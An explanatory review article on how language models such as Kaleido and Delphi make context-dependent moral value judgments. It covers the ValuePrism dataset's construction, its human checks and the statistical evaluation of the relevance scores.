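# Context-conditioned value judgments in language models

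## Values, situations and judgments: the question and its terms

A context-conditioned value judgment is a judgment of an act that depends on both a stated value and the circumstances of the act. People make such judgments every day, mostly without naming the values. Since the early 2020s, researchers have also trained language models to make them. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word, and it can answer a question by continuing the text that contains it. *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) presented Kaleido, the best-known model for this purpose. Kaleido takes a short description of a situation, lists values that may matter there, and labels each one as a reason for or against the act.

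Sorensen and colleagues use the case of "telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings" to illustrate what the model should output. Honesty and the friend's well-being are both relevant here, the first counting against the lie and the second in favour of it. Economic well-being, which would matter a good deal to someone thinking of leaving a job, is irrelevant because nobody's income depends on what the friend hears. A person who understands all this still has to decide how much honesty counts against kindness, and then whether to tell the lie.

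That case illustrates the subject's six basic terms. A *situation* is a short description of an act or circumstance that someone is to judge. A *value description* names a value, right or duty in ordinary words, such as "honesty" or "friend's well-being", and the model receives it as text. *Relevance* is whether a value bears on a situation. *Valence* is whether a relevant value supports the act, opposes it, or could do either. *Weight* is how much a relevant value counts compared with the others. The *verdict* is the overall judgment of the act, based on all the relevant values together.

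ValuePrism, the dataset used to train Kaleido, gives honesty the valence "either" in the situation "using your friend's coupon for a purchase". Honesty is clearly relevant, but whether it supports or opposes the action depends on whether the friend gave permission, which the description leaves out.

A model can get any one of these right and another wrong. If it counts economic well-being among the reasons about the white lie, it has made an error of relevance, even if it handles honesty perfectly. Errors of valence often come from missing or mistaken information about the world. In another ValuePrism situation, someone gives a Bluetooth speaker to a school for the deaf. A model could correctly pick out the students' needs as relevant but count them in favour of the gift, failing to account for how little use a speaker is to deaf students. Weight is harder still. For a man driving 50 miles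 an hour over the limit to get his wife to hospital, the dataset lists safety as opposing and well-being as supporting. Both labels would stay the same at five miles an hour over, though most people would think the balance very different. A model can also reach a sensible verdict for bad reasons, such as condemning the white lie on grounds of money, so agreement with people about verdicts is weak evidence that it has the rest right.

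### Values, rights and duties

"Value" has so far covered several kinds of things, which Sorensen and colleagues divide into three in what they call a commonsense framework. *Values* are intrinsic goods or ideals that people pursue or cherish, such as happiness, justice or freedom. *Duties* are moral obligations or responsibilities that people owe to others or to society. They are reasons for acting that hold whether or not the person wants to act and do not easily give way to competing concerns, and breaking one may justify blame or guilt. *Rights* are entitlements or claims that individuals have against others or society, usually on moral or legal grounds. Some are positive, such as a right to education, and some are negative, such as a right not to be enslaved.

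The ValuePrism entry for "robbing for eating" has all three on both sides. GPT-4, a large model from the company OpenAI, wrote the entries.

| Type | Supports the act | Opposes the act |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Survival; well-being | Security; justice |
| Right | Right to food | Right to property |
| Duty | Duty to survive | Duty to respect others' property; duty to uphold the law |

The three types overlap. The victim's right to property and the robber's duty to respect it seem to be the same consideration, so the number of entries on a side is a poor guide to the number of independent reasons there. Sorensen and colleagues at first had GPT-4 label each duty as perfect (owed to a particular individual) or imperfect (general, owed to nobody in particular), but they ignored the labels when constructing the final dataset. The types also don't determine how much weight a consideration has. A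 duty is by definition a strong reason, but that does not make every duty stronger than every value.

### Value pluralism and three views it is not

The framework rests on *value pluralism*, the view in moral philosophy that there are several basic values, which do not reduce to one another or to a single higher value. *Monism* is the view that there is only one ultimate value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006, revised 2023) describes a typical monist, a utilitarian who holds that only pleasure, or happiness, is valuable in itself, and that things like friendship are valuable only to the extent that they contribute to it. Such a monist would judge the white lie by whether telling it produces more happiness than not telling it. W. D. Ross, a pluralist, thought that there are several basic duties with no common feature to which they could be reduced. On that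 view, honesty still counts against the lie even when the lie makes everybody happier.

One of the main arguments for pluralism is based on regret. Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams observed that a person can choose rightly and still reasonably regret the option given up. This is odd if the options differ only in how much of the same thing they contain, since nobody should regret taking more of it. If the values differ in kind, the regret makes sense, because the option given up, though less good, was good in another way. But pluralists must then explain how to compare values that share no common measure. Some conclude that certain values cannot be ranked against each other at all, while others, including James Griffin, deny that this follows from pluralism. Sorensen's doctoral dissertation, *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (2025), which includes the Kaleido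 work, makes incommensurability part of the definition of pluralism, a stronger claim than many pluralists accept.

A model can list honesty and friendship separately without its makers being pluralists at this level. Almost everyone, monists included, accepts that many things are valuable, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a monist may recommend deciding by several values if people who do so tend to choose better. Sorensen and colleagues say they draw inspiration from pluralism without taking a firm position in the philosophical dispute.

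Pluralism is also distinct from *relativism*, which holds that no moral system is more correct than another. A pluralist can say that someone who sees no reason against lying is mistaken. In *Moral pluralism*, Weinstock (1998) distinguishes the two by the pluralist's view that reason limits what can count as a moral value. *Political pluralism* concerns government and power, for instance how far a state may restrict people from acting on their own values. Some liberals defend it by appealing to value pluralism, but one can defend toleration without that premise.

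Disagreement between people is distinct from pluralism, though writing about AI often conflates the two. Two friends may accept the same values and still disagree about the white lie because one gives honesty more weight. Two monists may disagree about which choice will bring more happiness. Sorensen's dissertation treats the assumption that everyone shares the same values as a form of monism, yet a whole society could agree on a dozen irreducible values. A model might therefore capture conflicts of value within one person's judgment without capturing differences between people's judgments, or the reverse.

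### What a single label leaves out

Most systems that judge text are trained on labels. Several *raters* (people whose judgments researchers record) assess each item, and the dataset's makers keep the majority answer. If six of ten raters find the white lie acceptable, the label is "acceptable", as it would be if all ten had agreed, so a model trained on the label cannot distinguish a split group from a unanimous one.

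Majority labels can discard real differences in values as well as mistakes. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) argue that in subjective tasks such as detecting hate speech, raters often differ systematically, in ways that reflect their values. They trained one model to predict each rater's answer as a separate task, using a shared representation of the text. Across seven yes-or-no classification tasks, it did as well as or better than models trained on merged labels. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) notes that majority labels assume, among other things, that a single fixed truth exists and that disagreement is noise. Its model of individual raters improved the prediction of their ratings by 22 per cent over a baseline that ignored who was rating, and the prediction of how much they vary by 33 per cent. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reaches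 a similar result with fewer models by grouping raters who tend to agree and modelling each group instead of each person. The evidence is fairly consistent, but it comes from classifying text. Extending it to moral judgments of acts is plausible but needs separate tests.

Keeping every rater's label recovers only part of the lost information. Suppose now that all ten raters find the white lie acceptable. The label "acceptable" records their verdicts accurately but omits that each of them weighed honesty and set it aside. To capture that, a dataset has to record values as well as verdicts.

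Newer general-purpose models have a related weakness. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared language models with people on detailed real-life dilemmas. The models matched human judgments where people largely agreed, but where people were divided, the models failed to reproduce the spread of opinion and relied on a narrower set of values. Training towards averages would produce such a pattern, but other causes could too.

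### Delphi, which went straight to the verdict

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) presented Delphi, a well-known predecessor of Kaleido that takes a situation and returns a verdict without first listing values. Delphi learned from the Commonsense Norm Bank, which holds 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations by crowdworkers. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes these crowdworkers as mainly educated, white and American. Delphi returns "it's good" for "helping a friend" and "it's bad" for "helping a friend spread fake news". It rates killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong.

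So a model can react to context without any explicit values, but the reasons for its reaction stay hidden. The 2025 article observes that "lying to protect my loved one's feelings" involves a conflict between the norms against lying and against hurting loved ones. Delphi answers such a case with a short phrase, so a user who disagrees cannot tell whether the disagreement is about relevance, valence or weight.

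The verdict can also be ambiguous. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a reply to the Delphi paper, objects that the training data mix moral judgments with other kinds. Delphi labels drinking soy milk when you have a soy allergy "bad", which is surely medical advice. Whether I should do my homework may have different answers depending on whether the question is about my desires, my goals or the rules, and on this account only the question about rules is ethical. Separate value descriptions help here, since "health" and "duty to keep a promise" at least show which sort of "bad" is meant.

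### A few terms from machine learning

*Fine-tuning* means training a model further on examples of one task after it has learned language in general. Sorensen and colleagues fine-tuned Flan-T5, a language model with three billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on four tasks together: generating a value for a situation, judging its relevance, judging its valence, and explaining the connection. They did not train it to judge a value's weight.

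GPT-4 wrote the examples that Kaleido learned from. In this method, called distillation, a large *teacher* model writes training examples for a smaller *student* model. Distillation produces many examples cheaply. It also means that Kaleido learned what counts as relevant from the values GPT-4 listed for each situation, and only indirectly from what people find relevant.

A model performs a task *zero-shot* when it has not been trained on examples of that task and the prompt contains none. Sorensen and colleagues tested Kaleido zero-shot on ETHICS, a collection of crowdworkers' moral judgments sorted by moral theory, to find out whether what it had learned about values, rights and duties would carry over to other ways of framing morality.

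Kaleido can give more than a yes or a no because a language model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Sorensen and colleagues calculate a *relevance score* by comparing the probabilities of the answer words "relevant" and "irrelevant". If a model gave "relevant" a probability of 0.72 and "irrelevant" 0.18, with the remainder spread over other words, the score would be 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.18) = 0.8. They calculate valence scores the same way, from the probabilities of the words for each direction. A relevance score does not measure how much a value matters to the decision. If honesty scores 0.95 and friendship 0.6, the model gives "relevant" a larger share of the probability for honesty, but friendship might still matter more.

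Readers can take such a number at face value only if the model is well *calibrated*, meaning that its probabilities match frequencies. Of all the values it scores at 0.8, about 80% should be relevant. A model can rank values in the right order but still be badly calibrated, for example if all its scores are too high. Researchers can often fix this by fitting a simple correction on examples with known answers, as Sorensen and colleagues did for Kaleido's verdicts.

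### Three questions to put to such a model

Sorensen and colleagues directly tested how well Kaleido identifies which values matter in a situation. They asked 18 people about each of 700 values, rights and duties and compared their answers with the model's scores.

*Context sensitivity* means that a model's judgment changes when a morally relevant detail changes and stays the same when the new detail is irrelevant. Sorensen's dissertation describes Kaleido as sensitive to situational changes. The 2023 paper bases that claim on an illustration, which it calls a qualitative experiment, using three versions of a situation in which one person kisses another. It also reports that other variations behaved the same way.

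Sorensen and colleagues found that the more evenly Kaleido's combined output was spread over the possible verdicts, the more likely the situation was to be ambiguous or controversial. This spread therefore helps to predict whether people will disagree. To explain why one person accepts the white lie and another rejects it, a model also needs some information about the two people.

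## Where the training examples come from, and whose values they hold

People wrote the situations in ValuePrism, and GPT-4 wrote nearly everything else. If GPT-4 rarely mentions a value, Kaleido had little chance to learn about it. So the question of whose values the model holds begins with how Sorensen and colleagues made the dataset and how they checked it. (A clinical instrument from 2026 also goes by the name VALUEPRISM. It is a different work.)

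### From 1.3 million queries to 31,000 situations

The situations come from the public demo of Delphi. Between 2021 and 2023, visitors typed 1.3 million queries into it, after agreeing that researchers could record and use what they wrote. The team gave a Flan-T5 model a few hand-picked examples and used it to discard queries that did not describe an action or had nothing to do with morality. They removed questions with a keyword search.

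A disproportionate share of the queries was toxic or sexually explicit. Flan-T5 labelled those too, and the team drew 95% of the final situations from the milder queries and 5% from the toxic or explicit ones, so that a model trained on the data could still handle offensive cases. This filtering also made the dataset more varied, raising the ratio of distinct two-word sequences to dataset length from 0.23 to 0.36.

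Sorensen and colleagues describe the 31,000 remaining situations as real-life ones, and many are, such as "calling your dad on his birthday". Others look more like attempts to test a machine, such as "killing a potato to save a frog". When the team grouped similar situations automatically, by far the largest group held 732 versions of stealing bread to relieve hunger. The next largest, about giving to charity, had 81. Smaller groups included 77 situations about killing or saving mosquitoes, 68 about killing a bear, and 68 about the trolley problem, which asks whether to kill one person to save several. Delphi's makers had used the bear in their own examples, so visitors were probably trying out variations. The collection is a better record of what people type into a machine that judges right and wrong than of the choices they actually face.

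### What GPT-4 wrote

Between May and July 2023, the team sent each situation to GPT-4 with the same instructions. The prompt defined values, rights and duties, and asked for all the potentially relevant ones that people may hold, including ones that conflict. For each, GPT-4 had to write a rationale of one to three sentences and label its valence. It could also answer that none of a given type were relevant, as it did for rights in the birthday call example. The prompt did not mention any culture, religion or other group, so it left the choice of whose views to include to GPT-4.

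Here is the full entry for "declaring your complete income to a government's tax collection agency", with the rationales shortened:

| Type | Consideration | Valence | Rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Honesty | Supports | It gives a truthful picture of your finances |
| Value | Social responsibility | Supports | It helps to pay for public programmes and services |
| Value | Financial security | Either | It may cost you money now but avoids fines later |
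| Right | Right to privacy | Opposes | It reveals personal financial information |
| Duty | Duty to obey the law | Supports | Most jurisdictions require accurate reporting |
| Duty | Duty to contribute to society's welfare | Supports | Taxes pay for public goods |

Across all the situations, GPT-4 produced about 218,000 such considerations, or roughly seven per situation.

| Type | Total | Distinct wordings | Average per situation |
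|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 97,700 | 4,200 | 3.15 |
| Rights | 49,000 | 4,600 | 1.58 |
| Duties | 71,600 | 12,800 | 2.31 |

On average, each distinct value therefore appears about 23 times and each distinct duty between five and six times. The duties are less varied than they look, because "duty to tell the truth", "duty to be truthful" and "duty to be honest" are counted as three different duties.

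The team turned this material into training examples for all four of Kaleido's tasks. For the relevance task, the team used values that GPT-4 had listed for other situations as the irrelevant examples.

The team used GPT-4 to write the lists because making a complete list is hard work. They report anecdotally that they could write more accurate lists than GPT-4 but often missed things that it included. Paying crowdworkers to write a dataset of this size would have cost too much. GPT-4 cost $1,043.80 in total, less than a quarter of the $4,680 that the team then spent on having people check a tenth of its output.

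### Checking the entries

For that check, three crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged the entries for each of about 3,000 situations. They unanimously marked 91% of the values, rights and duties as good and 87% of the valence labels as correct. The dataset, whose text a model wrote in bulk, therefore contains little outright nonsense.

The bar was fairly low, however. The form defined a good entry as relevant, sensible and reasonable, and told workers to count an entry as reasonable if someone else could think it, even if they disagreed with it themselves. Workers also barely agreed on which entries were bad. Of their individual judgments, 97% were "good", and all three workers approved about 91% of entries, which is the share expected if each had rejected 3% at random (0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97). Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when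 they agree perfectly, was 0.04 for quality and 0.12 for valence. Sorensen and colleagues correctly note that kappa tends to be low when nearly all the answers are the same, but with so little agreement about which entries were bad, the check had little power to find them.

The form also let workers tick a box and write down any value, right or duty that GPT-4 had missed. They did so 0.35% of the time, and the team concludes that people did not find it easy to think of missing ones. But workers may have left the box blank to avoid extra typing. Approving a list is also much easier than noticing what it lacks. Most people would accept all six considerations about declaring one's income, and few would notice that the list omits fairness to other taxpayers or a pacifist's objection to paying for an army.

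### Asking 613 Americans

The second study asked 613 annotators about their own views. The team recruited them through CloudResearch, a service that can target people by demographic group, and tried to reach groups that language models treat unfairly, according to earlier work. The annotators gave 31,000 responses to 683 values, rights and duties from 100 situations. They said whether they personally agreed with each one as a claim about the act, and whether the list left out any opinion or perspective they held.

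On average, they agreed with the entries 81% of the time and reported a missing perspective 30% of the time. The lower agreement is not surprising, since a person can find a consideration reasonable without sharing it. But 30% is far higher than the 0.35% in the first study. The two rates may not measure quite the same thing, and many of the answers said little. Some people wrote only "yes", without saying what was missing. Others wrote things like "do what is correct", which fit none of the three types, a weakness of the framework that Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge. Still, even if nine in ten of these answers identified no real gap, the remaining 3% would be more than eight times the first study's rate. How often people find gaps seems to depend a great deal on whether someone asks them directly.

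The team then compared groups by age, gender, race, politics, sexual orientation, religion, religiosity and education, and found no significant differences after correcting for the number of tests. Before the correction, two of the 32 tests fell below the usual 5% threshold. Men were more likely than others to report a missing perspective, and straight people were less likely to. One or two such results would be expected by chance.

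The study gives only weak evidence that ValuePrism represents these groups equally well, partly because many of the groups were small. Three respondents were Hindu, seven were Buddhist and seven were Jewish. The published breakdowns by age, gender and politics each add up to 468 people, so about a quarter of the 613 do not appear in them. White respondents agreed with 80.5% of entries and Hispanic respondents with 76.8%, with standard errors (a measure of how far a figure may be off by chance) of 3.1 and 7.4 percentage points. With standard errors of that size, the study could easily have missed a real gap of ten points. The standard errors are probably too large, though, because they seem to treat each person as a single yes-or-no answer. The 35 bisexual respondents reported a missing perspective 57% of the time, against 29% for the 390 straight respondents. That is a big difference, but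 differences like it can turn up by chance when comparing dozens of small groups, and only a larger survey could settle whether it is real.

The tests also compared average agreement across all the entries, which can hide disagreements that run in opposite directions. For "giving people things for free", GPT-4 listed personal responsibility, because people should perhaps earn what they receive. Eight of nine conservatives agreed, but only four of 16 liberals did. For sheltering a fugitive in Pennsylvania in 1851, GPT-4 listed a duty to protect life, and 16 of 17 liberals agreed, compared with seven of 17 conservatives. Sorensen and colleagues picked these cases because they were the most divided of the 683, so chance explains some of the gap. But if such differences are real, they largely cancel out in the averages, which were 80% for conservatives and 83% for liberals.

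High agreement can also result from leaving out minority values, because the remaining entries would be the ones most people accept. The team takes the 81% to mean that most of ValuePrism consists of values that people share.

Every annotator lived in the United States, where CloudResearch operates. The team names this as a limitation and cites earlier evidence that datasets represent the values of some nationalities better than others. Sorensen's 2025 dissertation repeats the figures and the limitation unchanged. It also reports, from separate work, that grouping people by the values behind their judgments predicts those judgments far better than grouping them by demographics. If that holds here, comparing demographic groups was a poor way to find differences in values, and people within each group may have disagreed considerably.

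### The human-rights check

The team also compared ValuePrism with the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They extracted 41 rights from the declaration by hand. For each one, they used a model that estimates whether one sentence implies another to find the 20 closest rights in ValuePrism, then checked by hand whether any matched. They found a match for 40 of the 41, which they report as 97.5%.

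The exception was protection from arbitrary interference with one's privacy, family, home or correspondence. Yet the dataset does contain "right to privacy", for instance in the income entry above, so either the search missed it or the team thought it too narrow to count. Some of the other matches are loose. The right to an international order in which human rights can be fully realised is matched with "the right to freedom", and the clause allowing the law to limit people's rights is matched with "legal autonomy".

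None of this changes the result much, since ValuePrism clearly names most of the rights in the Declaration. But a right passes this test if it appears once anywhere in the dataset, so the test does not measure whether the right to seek asylum, for example, comes up in the situations where it matters. The test also covers only rights, which make up less than a quarter of the entries, so GPT-4 could have passed it without ever mentioning a concept like karma.

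### One model as the source of every value

Even with these checks, one model wrote every value in the dataset. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that using GPT-4 may have introduced a majority bias and limited the data to the values of certain groups, and they do not claim that ValuePrism is a comprehensive set of representative human values. One of their stated aims was to find out which values GPT-4 contains, and they note that the answer does not extend to other language models. They also restrict the dataset to research and rule out using it for advice or real decisions. The evidence supports these modest claims better than the claim that the dataset "represents diverse values".

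Later studies of other text written by models suggest that the risk is real. The closest to ValuePrism is *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), which compared the morals that people drew from stories with those that GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, wrote for them. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each labelled the morals using the ten basic values of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. With either labeller, GPT-4o's morals over-represented values that were already common in the human ones, such as security and benevolence, and under-represented rarer ones, such as power, achievement and hedonism. Far more of the human morals expressed none of the ten values. When GPT-4o did the labelling, the figures were 35.9% of the human morals and 2.6% of GPT-4o's, and when Gemini did it, they were 4.8% and 0.1%. People's morals seem to fit a fixed list of values less neatly than GPT-4o's, much like the answers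 in the CloudResearch study that did not fit values, rights and duties.

*Lessons Without Borders?* also refers to experiments in which people strongly preferred the model's morals to human ones. So people can like a set of values that is narrower than what people would have written.

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* found that models drew on a narrower set of values than people did. The researchers sorted people's and models' reasons into 60 values, and the most common ones were much the same for both. But human reasons had consistently higher entropy, meaning they were spread more widely across the values, whether people mostly agreed about a dilemma or were divided.

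One likely cause is alignment training, in which developers train a model to follow instructions and suit human preferences. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of research that applies psychological tests to language models, concludes that this training reduces the range of values that models express. The problem extends beyond GPT-4. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to create dilemmas, and warns that the results may lean towards Western frameworks.

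ValuePrism may suffer less from this than the other material. A model asked for the moral of a story gives one answer, probably a common one, whereas the ValuePrism prompt called for every value that people might hold, including conflicting ones. I expect this to help with values that GPT-4 has learned well but rarely mentions, and to help much less with values it has learned little about. The human checks could not have distinguished these two kinds of values, because people were reacting to GPT-4's lists. A better test would have people from many countries write their own lists before seeing GPT-4's.

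Using several models instead of one might not have added much. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) gave ten leading models 3,000 real-life dilemmas and recorded which values their choices favoured. Every pair of models correlated at 0.99 or above, while the 47 human participants varied widely. This contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated, because at least part of the comparison sets averages of many model answers against the profiles of individual people, and averaging removes variation. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) also found that models cluster tightly at the edge of the range of human values, covering less of it than any human population does. Smaller open models were more scattered. However, both studies measured which values models favour, and two models with the same preferences could still list different considerations when asked for everything relevant.

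Collecting values from people can also leave gaps. PRISM, a dataset of people's preferences unrelated to ValuePrism, drew on several countries, but *PLURAL* (2026) points out that PRISM has nine respondents from India, nine from Japan, one each from Brazil and Malaysia, and none from Zimbabwe. One respondent cannot represent a country, and such data may not contain a wider range of values than GPT-4 could produce when asked for breadth.

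A third option is to add the missing values by hand. In *VISPA*, Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built a method for making a model's answers reflect several perspectives. It chooses from a pool of 31 values, including face, karma, honour and spirituality, which they added because they thought existing work under-represented such values. They also tested the method on benchmarks that include Value Kaleidoscope. Other work has used ValuePrism's entries in place of human raters. Uses like these carry GPT-4's omissions into the test. If a benchmark treats GPT-4's lists as the correct answers, a reply that mentions karma gets credit for it only if GPT-4 listed karma.

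## Relevance: does this value bear on this situation?

Kaleido learned relevance from the lists of values that GPT-4 wrote for situations in ValuePrism. Those lists contain only values that GPT-4 listed as relevant, so a model trained on them alone would learn to answer "yes" every time. Sorensen and colleagues therefore also paired each situation with values from other situations' lists and labelled those pairs irrelevant. For example, "duty to respect others' property" is labelled "Yes" for "Steal food for starving children" because GPT-4 listed it for that situation, while "punctuality" is labelled "No" for "Making dinner that I like but nobody else does" because it came from another situation's list.

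The relevance data contain 437,000 examples, with about one "No" for every "Yes". The team kept a tenth of the situations out of training to use for testing. They trained Flan-T5 on Kaleido's four tasks together, with a label at the start of each input identifying the task, and relevance made up 40% of the mixture. Training took 19 hours on two graphics processors. The relevance score is the probability of the affirmative answer divided by the total probability of the two possible answers. The paper calls these answers "relevant" and "irrelevant", but its published examples use "Yes" and "No".

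Most of the irrelevant pairs are easy. A model can reject punctuality for an unpopular dinner because the two are unrelated, without understanding why values matter. Loyalty would be harder to reject for a white lie told to a stranger, because it suits the topic but doesn't apply to the case. Random pairing will rarely produce such examples. It can also produce wrong labels. If GPT-4 left out a common value such as respect for a situation where it matters, the pair may be labeled "No", and the model then learns that the value is irrelevant there.

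### From 100 candidates to one list

Kaleido generates values one at a time, so producing a full list takes several steps. The system first generates 100 candidates with beam search, which keeps the most probable continuations as the model writes. It then scores each candidate for relevance and drops those below a threshold. Next, it removes near-duplicates, such as "duty to be honest" when "duty to tell the truth" is already on the list, by comparing both their wording and their sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. Finally, it calculates relevance and valence scores for the remaining values.

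The team chose the thresholds that produced the lists closest to GPT-4's on a held-out part of ValuePrism. GPT-4's lists therefore serve both as training data and as the standard for how much to cut. Users can change the thresholds to get longer or shorter lists.

The filter can let through values that fit the topic better than the act. One of the paper's randomly chosen outputs is for "high-fiving someone because their dog passed away". It lists compassion and a right to grieve, which clearly matter, but also gratitude, on the grounds that the person is thankful for support from friends and family. Gratitude often comes up after a death, but it has little to do with a high five.

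### Do people prefer Kaleido's lists to GPT-4's?

Sorensen and colleagues had crowdworkers compare lists from several versions of the system with GPT-4's lists for 200 test situations, with two people judging each. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each version won, so 50 means a tie with GPT-4. GPT-4's lists averaged 7.0 items.

| Version | Overall | Coverage | Accuracy | Items per list |
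|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 billion parameters | 58.3 | 71.1 | 62.5 | 8.3 |
| 3 billion (standard) | 55.5 | 65.1 | 58.9 | 8.2 |
| 770 million | 57.9 | 67.3 | 60.8 | 8.2 |
| 220 million | 44.9 | 59.0 | 50.8 | 8.1 |
| 60 million | 32.0 | 53.0 | 37.1 | 8.5 |
| 3 billion, longer lists | 58.0 | 86.1 | 69.0 | 11.1 |
| 3 billion, shorter lists | 39.0 | 27.4 | 32.4 | 5.0 |
| 3 billion, no relevance filter | 51.9 | 81.4 | 64.3 | 11.2 |
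| 3 billion, duplicates kept | 50.0 | 60.5 | 52.9 | 8.2 |
| 3 billion, whole list in one go | 42.5 | 37.9 | 40.0 | 6.8 |

The three largest models beat GPT-4 on every measure. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a student model can overtake its teacher by specialising, and that the relevance score helps by acting as a critic. The order among those three models means little because, with about 400 judgments per version, each figure has a standard error of roughly 2.5 points, about the size of the gaps between them.

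Length is a bigger problem for the comparison. The team notes that people preferred longer lists, and cites earlier work that found the same. That preference makes sense for coverage but less sense for accuracy, because every extra item is another chance to be wrong. Yet removing the relevance filter, which is meant to remove irrelevant items, raised the accuracy figure from 58.9 to 64.3. The crowdworkers probably gave some credit for length when they judged accuracy.

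Kaleido's standard lists are more than one item longer than GPT-4's. A straight line between the win rates of the shorter-list version (5.0 items, 39.0% overall) and the standard one (8.2 items, 55.5%) gives about 49% at seven items, roughly the length of GPT-4's lists. The same method gives 51% for coverage and 49% for accuracy. These estimates are crude, since the true relationship may not be linear, but they suggest that the 3-billion-parameter model roughly equals GPT-4 at equal length and that its lead comes from writing more. Length can't explain everything, because the 60-million-parameter model wrote 8.5 items per list and lost two comparisons in three. Matching GPT-4 with a small, open model that anyone can inspect would still be a useful result.

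The best evidence for the relevance filter comes from comparing the longer-list version, which has the filter, with the version without it, since both averaged about 11 items. The version with the filter won 58.0% of its comparisons with GPT-4, and the version without it won 51.9%. The difference is 6.1 points, with a standard error of around 3.5, so the filter probably helps, but the study is too small to be sure.

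### What the relevance score tracks

The main objection to the score is that it predicts what GPT-4 would have listed, which may differ from what people find relevant. If GPT-4 seldom mentions fairness to other taxpayers when someone declares their income, Kaleido will tend to score that value low, even if many people consider it important. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that the training objective is closer to predicting GPT-4's lists than human judgments, and they tested how well the lists approximate those judgments.

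One evaluation of Kaleido correlated the model's score for each of 700 values, rights and duties with the percentage of the item's 18 raters who marked it as relevant. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Model size | 60 million | 220 million | 770 million | 3 billion | 11 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with people | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

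These correlations are all very unlikely to be due to chance, but they are low. A correlation of 0.30 means the score accounts for about 9% of the variation in how many people found an item relevant. Bigger models did no better. The team notes that the 11-billion-parameter model gives much more confident scores and suggests that this overconfidence matches people's judgments poorly. That may be right, but with 700 items a correlation of 0.30 has a margin of error of about 0.07, so the dip to 0.25 may be noise.

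The correlation of 0.30 could make the model look worse than it is. The 700 items seem to be the same ones that the team used to test explanations and valence, which came from GPT-4's own lists for those situations. If so, nearly all of them were at least somewhat relevant, and that narrow range would have lowered the correlation. If the 700 did include values borrowed from other situations, easy distinctions like punctuality versus safety would have raised the correlation, and 0.30 would be a poor result.

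The human percentages are also noisy. When 80% of all people would call an item relevant, a sample of 18 will typically miss that figure by about nine points. Suppose the true percentages vary across items with a standard deviation of ten points, which is a guess. Even a model that predicted every true percentage exactly would then correlate at only about 0.73 with the samples, and Kaleido's 0.30 would rise to about 0.41 after correcting for the noise. Splitting the 18 raters into two groups of nine and correlating their answers would give an estimate of this ceiling from the paper's own data. The paper doesn't report one, so readers can't tell from it whether 0.30 is near the limit.

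Common values might raise the correlation. Safety and respect matter in many situations, so a model that always gave them high scores would agree with people to some extent without reading the situation. Scoring each value by how often it appears in ValuePrism, regardless of the situation, would give a baseline for this effect. Until someone does that, the evidence supports a weak link between the score and human judgment but leaves open how much of that link depends on context.

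### A model that matches sentences to values

Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, trained a similar model, ValueLlama, on better-founded labels. The model, an eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, judges whether a given sentence is relevant to a given value and whether it supports or opposes that value. Its training data combines ValuePrism with ValueBench, a collection of about 2,000 statements from 44 psychological questionnaires. The questionnaires determine which value each ValueBench statement belongs to.

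Ye and colleagues held back 50 values and 200 statements for testing. ValueLlama judged relevance correctly 90.0% of the time, Kaleido 83.5% and GPT-4 Turbo 79.8%. Kaleido did respectably, given that it was trained on acts, which are unlike questionnaire statements, and that all three models received the same prompt, in a format Kaleido had not learned.

The result transfers only partly to moral situations. A questionnaire statement such as "I believe that everyone deserves equal rights and opportunities" is written to express one value, so matching it to that value is much easier than working out which values bear on a white lie. The test probably also included irrelevant pairs that were easy to reject. An accuracy of 79.8% isn't possible with 200 pairs but is with 400 (319 correct), which fits 200 true pairs plus 200 random ones. Ye and colleagues say they drew the irrelevant pairs in their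 training data at random.

ValueLlama also uses relevance differently from Kaleido. If the probability of relevance is above 0.5 and the sentence supports or opposes the value, the value gets a score. Otherwise the model records it as unmeasured. A value just above the threshold is treated the same as one that is obviously relevant.

### How far people agree about what is at stake

A model can match people's views of relevance only to the extent that people agree with each other. Studies from 2025 and 2026 provide indirect evidence of how much they agree, and the level of agreement varies considerably depending on what people were asked to judge.

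Annotators agree closely when someone has already named the consideration. In *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), two experts independently graded whether models' answers to moral dilemmas met particular criteria, such as mentioning a certain stakeholder. Cohen's kappa, the two-person counterpart of Fleiss' kappa, was 0.75. The kappa for the quality of ValuePrism's entries was only 0.04, though part of that difference arises because nearly every ValuePrism entry got the same answer.

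People agree less about which of two answers better identifies the important features. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) asked raters to compare answers on this, and on how well they weighed the features and reasoned from them. On average, 72.4% of raters sided with the majority in one experiment and 73.4% in the other. Kilov and colleagues confirm that this exceeds chance, but the margin is small enough to suggest that the raters shared a standard only loosely. The numbers of raters and comparisons imply about nine to twelve people per comparison, and if that many people each tossed a coin, the larger group would still average between 61% and 64%.

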